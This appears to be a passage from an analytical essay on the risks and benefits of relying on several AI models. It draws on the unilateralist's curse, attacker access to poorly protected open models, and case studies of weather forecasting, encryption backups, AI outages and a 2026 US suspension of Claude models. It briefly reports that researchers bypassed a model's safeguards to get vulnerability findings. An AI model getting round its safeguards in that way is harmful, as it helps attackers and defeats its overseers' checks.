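The calculation assumes that the models fail independently, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that real models are not fully independent. If the same cause would make all ten fail together, the chance of a disaster stays at 1 per cent. Similarity between models therefore weakens both the argument that variety is dangerous and the argument that it is protective. However, minority models may get less testing than the leader. Adding just one model with a 5 per cent chance of disaster to a leader with a 1 per cent chance raises the total to about 6 per cent.

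The danger also depends on what the extra models can do. A model on standby, for example, can't change a prescription. The service can keep most of the benefit of a second agent, with little of the danger, by running it on copies of past cases without access to live systems.

A second model can reduce the danger if both must approve any irreversible step. If each model wrongly approves a disastrous step 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will approve it 0.01 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about 0.3 per cent, which is less than a third of the risk with one model. But requiring both approvals also blocks more of the steps that patients need. If each model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of those steps, independently of the other, the pair blocks almost 10 per cent.

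### The unilateralist's curse

People who decide separately whether to release or use a dangerous model face a related problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several well-meaning agents, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for all of them. In one of their examples, many people could have brought European rabbits to Australia before the landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

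In their model, the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of the step is −1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises to about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

How well this fits AI depends on the decision. It closely fits publishing a model's parameters, because a single developer can do it and nobody can recall the copies, but not a hospital's choice of alarm, since other hospitals can keep their own. Developers also read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes the risk grow more slowly as the number of developers increases. The assumption that everyone cares only about the common good is doubtful for competing companies, but dropping it hardly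 makes the problem smaller, because a company that profits from a release has a reason to go ahead even if it expects the public to be worse off.

The curse also requires agents who act on their own estimates without considering what the others' restraint implies. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* analyses agents who do consider it. An agent's decision matters only if everyone else holds back, and that is itself evidence that the step is a bad idea. In one of its cases, 15 agents each have a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly whether the step is good. In the equilibrium that the post describes, an agent who thinks the step is good takes it only about 15 per cent of the time. The post's formulas give these chances that the group takes a harmful step:

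| How the 15 agents decide | Chance of taking a harmful step |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% |
| Each allows for the others' restraint | 43% |
| Majority vote | 2% |

Careful reasoning by each agent more than halves the risk, but about 18 per cent of the time it also leaves a beneficial step untaken. With a vote, both the risk and the chance of missing a beneficial step are far lower. Bostrom and colleagues likewise recommend sharing information, raising one's own threshold for acting or deferring to a group decision. For AI, that would mean a joint review before the release of any model whose misuse could do great harm.

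Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice, since much progress came from people who defied their peers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues respond that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset this pressure. A general duty to conform would also conflict with the case for minority models, which depends on some people using what most others have rejected. The argument for joint decisions is strongest for irreversible steps that affect people who had no say.

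### Attackers and less protected models

Minority models can also give attackers more choice. An attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the task and poorly protected, even if better models exist. If nine developers block misuse and the tenth doesn't, the whole set is roughly as well protected as the tenth developer's model.

There is recent evidence of this harm. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to freely available software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". In an earlier assessment, it judged that releases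 of capable open-source models probably make it easier for others to build similar ones, for defence as well as attack.

So the open models that protect users against a supplier's withdrawal also help attackers. The warning doesn't show how large this effect is, because it doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to commercial ones. A society with a single, closed model would still have had people reselling access to it. The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

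How much danger another model adds depends on what attackers can already get. An open model that is no more capable than existing open ones probably helps them little, but the first open model with some dangerous ability may help them a great deal. A society can also keep a variety of models without making them all public. A backup model on a hospital's closed network gives attackers almost nothing new, provided the hospital protects the model file as carefully as its other critical systems.

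### Harm that never reaches the score in time

Relying on a model can change which cases arrive later. Regret doesn't measure this effect. As Plaut and colleagues explain in a footnote, it compares the learner with the best alternative on the same sequence of inputs, even if the learner's own actions influenced that sequence.

Suppose Model A sends home many patients who return sicker, so that widespread use of it adds 0.2 to every model's weekly loss. Without that effect, A's loss would be 0.2 and Model B's 0.3. The service records 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so A looks better by 0.1. If the service had used B all along, its loss would have been only 0.3. Regret against B is negative every week, although B was the better choice.

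Using B for every patient in a few separate hospitals would reveal the mistake, as long as patients seldom moved between hospitals. Loss in those hospitals would fall to 0.3 while it stayed at 0.4 in the others. Running B as a standby on the same patients as A would not reveal the mistake, because B would be scored on the sicker patients that resulted from using A. The live share would have to consist of whole hospitals, because patients chosen at random would still include those sicker patients.

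Other harms appear too late for fixed share to respond usefully. Manski notes that short studies often measure only immediate outcomes, although people want to know, for instance, how children who attended a preschool programme fare as adults. If an AI tutor weakened pupils' ability to work alone and this became visible only after five years, the harm would not affect fixed share's weights for 260 weeks. By then the school would probably have replaced the tutor several times, and fixed share would be reducing the weight of a model that nobody used any more.

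Dividing people among models limits how many are exposed to a harm before anyone detects it. It also gives researchers a comparison group. If every pupil in the country had used the same tutor, it would be hard to tell its effects from everything else that changed in those five years. Having only 10 per cent of pupils use other tutors would allow a comparison but give little protection, because the other 90 per cent would still have used the harmful one.

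### Where variety lowers the worst loss

Whether variety is safer depends on how harm grows with the share of people who rely on the failed model. Suppose people could all use one model or divide equally among ten. Each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing completely, and the failure of a model everyone uses does 100 units of harm. With one model, the average harm is 1 unit.

| How harm grows with the share affected | Average harm with ten models | Example |
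|---|---|---|
| Any failure does the full 100 units | 9.6 | An agent that can damage a system everyone shares |
| In proportion to the share | 1.0 | Patients misjudged by a ward alarm |
| With the square of the share | 0.11 | Hospitals that can take in each other's patients, unless most fail at once |

Variety clearly helps in the last case, because a society copes much better with scattered failures than with one that happens everywhere. In the middle case, variety leaves the average harm unchanged but makes a total failure extremely unlikely, so its value depends on how much people want to avoid large disasters. Where any single failure does the full harm, variety multiplies the danger, and a society would do better to keep few such models, restrict what each can do alone and test them thoroughly.

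The same model can belong in different rows depending on its use. A language model that drafts advice for individual patients does harm roughly in proportion to the share of patients it serves, but the same model in control of a national prescribing system could harm everyone at once. A society can therefore use several models to draft advice while strictly limiting the control any model has over prescribing.

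## Three cases: weather forecasts, encryption standards and interrupted AI services

A hospital can lose access to a model because of an outage or a government order, or the model can keep running but become less accurate. Any working substitute, even a near-copy, will restore the service if access is lost, but if accuracy falls the hospital needs a model that makes different errors. Weather forecasting, encryption and commercial AI services offer real examples of both problems, and of organisations that kept an alternative in reserve.

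### Weather: physics and AI side by side

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run two kinds of model in parallel since 25 February 2025. The older system solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while the newer one, AIFS, learned from records of past weather. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July 2025 ECMWF added an AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that together show the range of likely weather. ECMWF has since upgraded both systems, and its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes the aim as combining their strengths, not replacing the physics-based one.

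ECMWF also runs AI models from Google DeepMind, Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA every day to compare them with its own. These models are tested backups that run on a small budget. Their scores are published, but support for them is limited.

In December 2025 the American weather agency, NOAA, introduced an AI forecast, an AI ensemble and a hybrid that combines the AI ensemble with the physics-based one. The AI forecast needs up to 99.7 per cent less computing than its traditional counterpart, according to HSToday's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the hybrid consistently did better than either ensemble alone in initial tests. Some of that gain may come simply from combining more forecasts, but it fits the argument for blending models when none is exactly right.

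In this case, the change came from the models rather than the weather. AI models began as minority models, and forecasting centres could see them overtake physics-based models because every model can be scored against each day's weather. Running AIFS beside the physics-based system adds only about 0.1 per cent to the energy used for a forecast. The older system accounts for nearly all of that energy, although it has fallen behind on many scores.

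ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has fallen furthest behind in predicting where tropical cyclones will go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two Google DeepMind models, FGN and GenCast, on 41 storms from 2025. FGN gave the better location forecast for about 90 per cent of them. The ensemble was the best of the three for only 7 per cent, or about three storms. It was the best for 23 per cent of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, when it was compared with a different version of GenCast and an NVIDIA model.

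Both Google DeepMind models tended to underestimate peak winds in the 2025 storms, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10 per cent. A forecaster could therefore use an AI model for a storm's position and the physics-based ensemble for its wind speed. But Chalumeau and colleagues measured the winds against data from ECMWF's own physics-based system, which may make the ensemble look more accurate than it is.

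The advantage in wind speed may not last either. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI system trained on both general weather data and a cyclone database. It predicts intensity better than a specialised regional model, and its track forecasts provide more than a day of extra lead time compared with the best global models. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have already adopted it.

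#### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

The case for keeping the physics depends more on what happens in conditions missing from AI models' training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training FourCastNet, an NVIDIA model, on weather from 1979 to 2015 with parts of the record removed. One version left out every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, along with a quarter of the data. A control version lost the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested it on all 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

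The control did about as well as a version trained on all the data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from these two versions reached pressures below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5 in these data. The version trained without strong cyclones never predicted a pressure below 980 hPa in its five-day forecasts of Lee. When Sun and colleagues started it from storms that were already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that they would weaken.

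This version was about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the strongest ones. A centre that judged it by average scores would not have known that it underestimated the intensity of the strongest cyclones until the first Category 5 storm arrived. Retraining didn't help, because no forecast from any of the five training runs reached the lowest pressures that occurred. Cohen and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of failure, in which models trained on the same dataset all miss the same rare group.

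FourCastNet did much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin in its training data. A version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones matched the full version on three of the 13 Category 5 storms in that basin. It could evidently apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

The experiment used one fairly old model and removed examples that real training data contain. It also didn't include a physics-based forecast, so it doesn't prove that one would have filled the gap. We can expect that it would because the equations of motion don't change for storms worse than any on record, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record*.

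Their own results are more favourable to AI. They compared how well four AI ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted whether temperatures and winds in 2022 would break the local record for that calendar month since 1979, and by how much. The scores included cases without a new record, so false alarms counted as well as misses. The AI ensembles did better on heat and cold at almost every lead time. As records fell by larger margins, their advantage grew on heat but shrank on wind. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found AI ahead on record-breaking heat in every region, and measurements from weather stations confirmed it.

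Earlier studies had found that AI models underestimate records. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that even a perfect forecaster can appear to do this if the forecast is a single average and researchers look only at days that turned out to be extreme. Suppose the right forecast for certain days is 41 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. About 2 per cent of those days will go above 43 °C, and on each of them the forecast will look more than two degrees too low. An ensemble avoids the problem because it can include the small probability of temperatures above 43 °C.

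The choice of score can also change which model ranks first. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that ECMWF's physics-based model predicts record-breaking weather much more often than AI models that issue a single forecast. It therefore tends to score better when researchers count only the extremes that happened, while AI tends to score better when false alarms are penalised heavily. An emergency service that must not miss a storm might reasonably choose a different model from a power company that pays for every false alarm.

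These findings are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A record temperature in one place may resemble weather elsewhere in a model's training data, whereas Sun and colleagues' first test removed strong cyclones worldwide from that data. The physics-based model is most valuable as insurance against such global gaps, which are probably rare. There is little evidence that it would correct many ordinary forecasts.

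ECMWF couldn't easily drop its physics-based model in any case. AI weather models mostly depend on physics-based systems for their training data and for the description of the current atmosphere that each forecast starts from, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). This dependence is a reason to maintain the physics-based model, though not necessarily to run its long and expensive ensemble forecasts. It also limits the protection gained from keeping both kinds of model, because an error in the starting conditions can spoil both forecasts.

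### Encryption: a backup built on different mathematics

A weather model's errors become visible within days. An encryption scheme seems secure until someone finds a way to break it, and an attacker who does may keep quiet.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen new encryption standards to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Its main scheme for agreeing on secret keys, ML-KEM, is secure only if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup called HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes. A breakthrough in solving the lattice problems might therefore break ML-KEM but leave HQC secure.

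HQC needs more computing than ML-KEM, and NIST expected to take until 2027 to finish the HQC standard. In the meantime, it told organisations to keep moving to the main standards. HQC is therefore hardly used. It is somewhere between a stored copy and a tested standby, because cryptographers continue to study it and programmers can prepare software for it.

The value of such a backup became clearer in July 2026, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key meant to take $2^{128}$ steps to break would take $2^{64}$, a reduction by a factor of about $2\times10^{19}$. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about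 $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no direct harm.

Those examining HAWK had become more capable by July, though the scheme hadn't changed, and nothing in its record could have predicted that. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one scheme in ten has a serious flaw, and each year of review has a 20 per cent chance of finding it. Two years without a discovery reduce the probability of a flaw only from 10 to 6.6 per cent. Because HAWK had no recorded losses, it would have kept its weight under fixed share until the attack appeared.

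How much a standby helps after such a discovery depends on what the scheme protects. An attacker who can break a signature scheme can forge new signatures, and changing schemes largely stops that. If a key-agreement scheme is broken, an attacker who has stored years of intercepted messages can read them all, and switching to HQC would protect only future messages.

Records that must stay secret for decades need both schemes from the start. A sender can combine a key from each, so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme has a 5 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent. If each scheme's 5 per cent includes a 1 per cent chance of a discovery that breaks both, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.2 per cent. Unlike a standby, this combination protects records before anyone knows about a flaw, but it adds computing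 and data to every connection.

AI could increase that shared risk. A model that can find a flaw in one scheme for $100,000 can be used on the backup next, and the difference in mathematics is less of an obstacle for a model with expertise in both fields. But AI also makes testing the backup much cheaper. Spending money on trying to break HQC would probably do more good than persuading a small share of users to rely on it now.

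### AI services: outages

The most common problem with commercial AI assistants is loss of access. Ookla, a company that tracks internet performance, analysed problem reports from American users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever one service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

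Part of this rise comes from the way Ookla counted. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, and those quiet months lowered the median for the whole period. Later growth in users could therefore push a day with ordinary problems over the threshold. The count also doesn't show how long a service was down, or whether it was down for everyone.

Even so, the figures are a good reason to keep a second assistant. ChatGPT was disrupted on only two days in the quarter, so someone who relied on Claude and kept a ChatGPT account would have had an undisrupted assistant on at least 37 of Claude's 39 bad days, however correlated the failures were. The substitute only had to be working, even if it was no more accurate than Claude and made the same mistakes.

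A rival assistant is less useful as a backup if both run on the same infrastructure. Ookla's data also include failures at two large cloud providers, Amazon's AWS on 20 October 2025 and Microsoft's Azure on 29 October, and such failures can quickly affect AI users. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (September 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had all gone down on the same day because of shared cloud infrastructure. This newsletter account is much weaker evidence than an incident report from one of the companies would be.

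In November, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on such hidden connections. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) summarises its two main categories of risk, which a company can face separately. Concentration risk comes from depending on the same suppliers or infrastructure. Correlation risk arises when systems keep running but make similar bad decisions because they have similar training data or decision logic.

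The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Its advice is still sound. A company should find out which models, data and clouds its products depend on before it counts those products as separate.

### AI services: the June 2026 suspension

People who refer to "the Anthropic suspension" usually mean an American government order of 12 June 2026, which was separate from the Pentagon's decision in March to stop using Anthropic's products. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. Some accounts, including *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026), describe an order to cut off every customer in the world. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable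 5* (2026), the company itself suspended access for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Both models were available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

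Few users could have come to depend on models that were three days old. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that access to the company's other models continued throughout, so most customers could return to the model they had used the week before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro also had almost the same score as Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. The suspension was therefore a very mild test. Suspending a model that hospitals had spent two years building into their records systems would have been a much harsher one.

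In the units of the break-even calculations, if being without a model causes a loss of 0.4 a week, a 19-day interruption causes a loss of about 1.1. Even a low upkeep of 0.01 a week for a standby totals 2 units over 200 weeks, so one such interruption in four years wouldn't justify it. But an account with a rival provider that charges per request costs almost nothing while idle, and is usually enough for staff who only type questions into a chatbot.

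Rival companies can also be subject to the same government. The US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (Information Matters, 2026) reports that the restriction lasted 12 days and ended on 9 July. For a few days around the end of June, most users could get neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's newest model.

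More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the curbs on Anthropic. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports two of their arguments: the ban made it harder to find and repair software flaws, and Anthropic's models were only a small advance on rivals such as the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, which remained freely available. The second argument weakens the first, because defenders who could use Kimi lost little if it was nearly as good.

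The type of backup that helps depends on the cause of the interruption.

| Backup for a hosted model | Shared cloud fails | Government restricts the model | Model loses accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model through another cloud | Works | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Rival model on the same cloud | Doesn't work | Works, unless the order covers both | Works only if its errors differ |
| Open model on the user's own computers | Works | Probably works | Works only if its errors differ |

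The suspension confirmed the first row's weakness. Fable 5 was also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers lost it there too.

The order also gave businesses another reason to use several AI suppliers, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). This weakens the claim that markets alone will keep too little variety, at least the variety needed to protect against losing access to a supplier.

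#### The British review

A country has to consider failures that affect all its hospitals and firms at once. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had told the business department to assess urgently what would happen if British consumers and businesses lost access to the most advanced AI models. *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a post by Lumenova AI, which sells AI governance tools, describes the review's economic and security parts. The economic part covers what firms lose if they have to wait even a few weeks for a new model while competitors abroad use it. The security part covers whether foreign users of such a model could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone repairs them.

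The two parts need different backups. Most firms would lose little by using last month's best model for a few weeks, so an older model or one from a rival developer would be an adequate backup. In cyber defence, a slightly weaker substitute may not be enough, because the attacker may have the better model. Britain would then need early access to new models or an agreement with the American government, and keeping more old models would not help much.

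An open model on British computers would protect against a longer interruption, but only if Britain controls enough computers to run it. The country hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A model's parameters fit on a few disks, but running the model for a whole health service during a crisis could require a large part of that 0.1 per cent, when every other public service would want the same machines.
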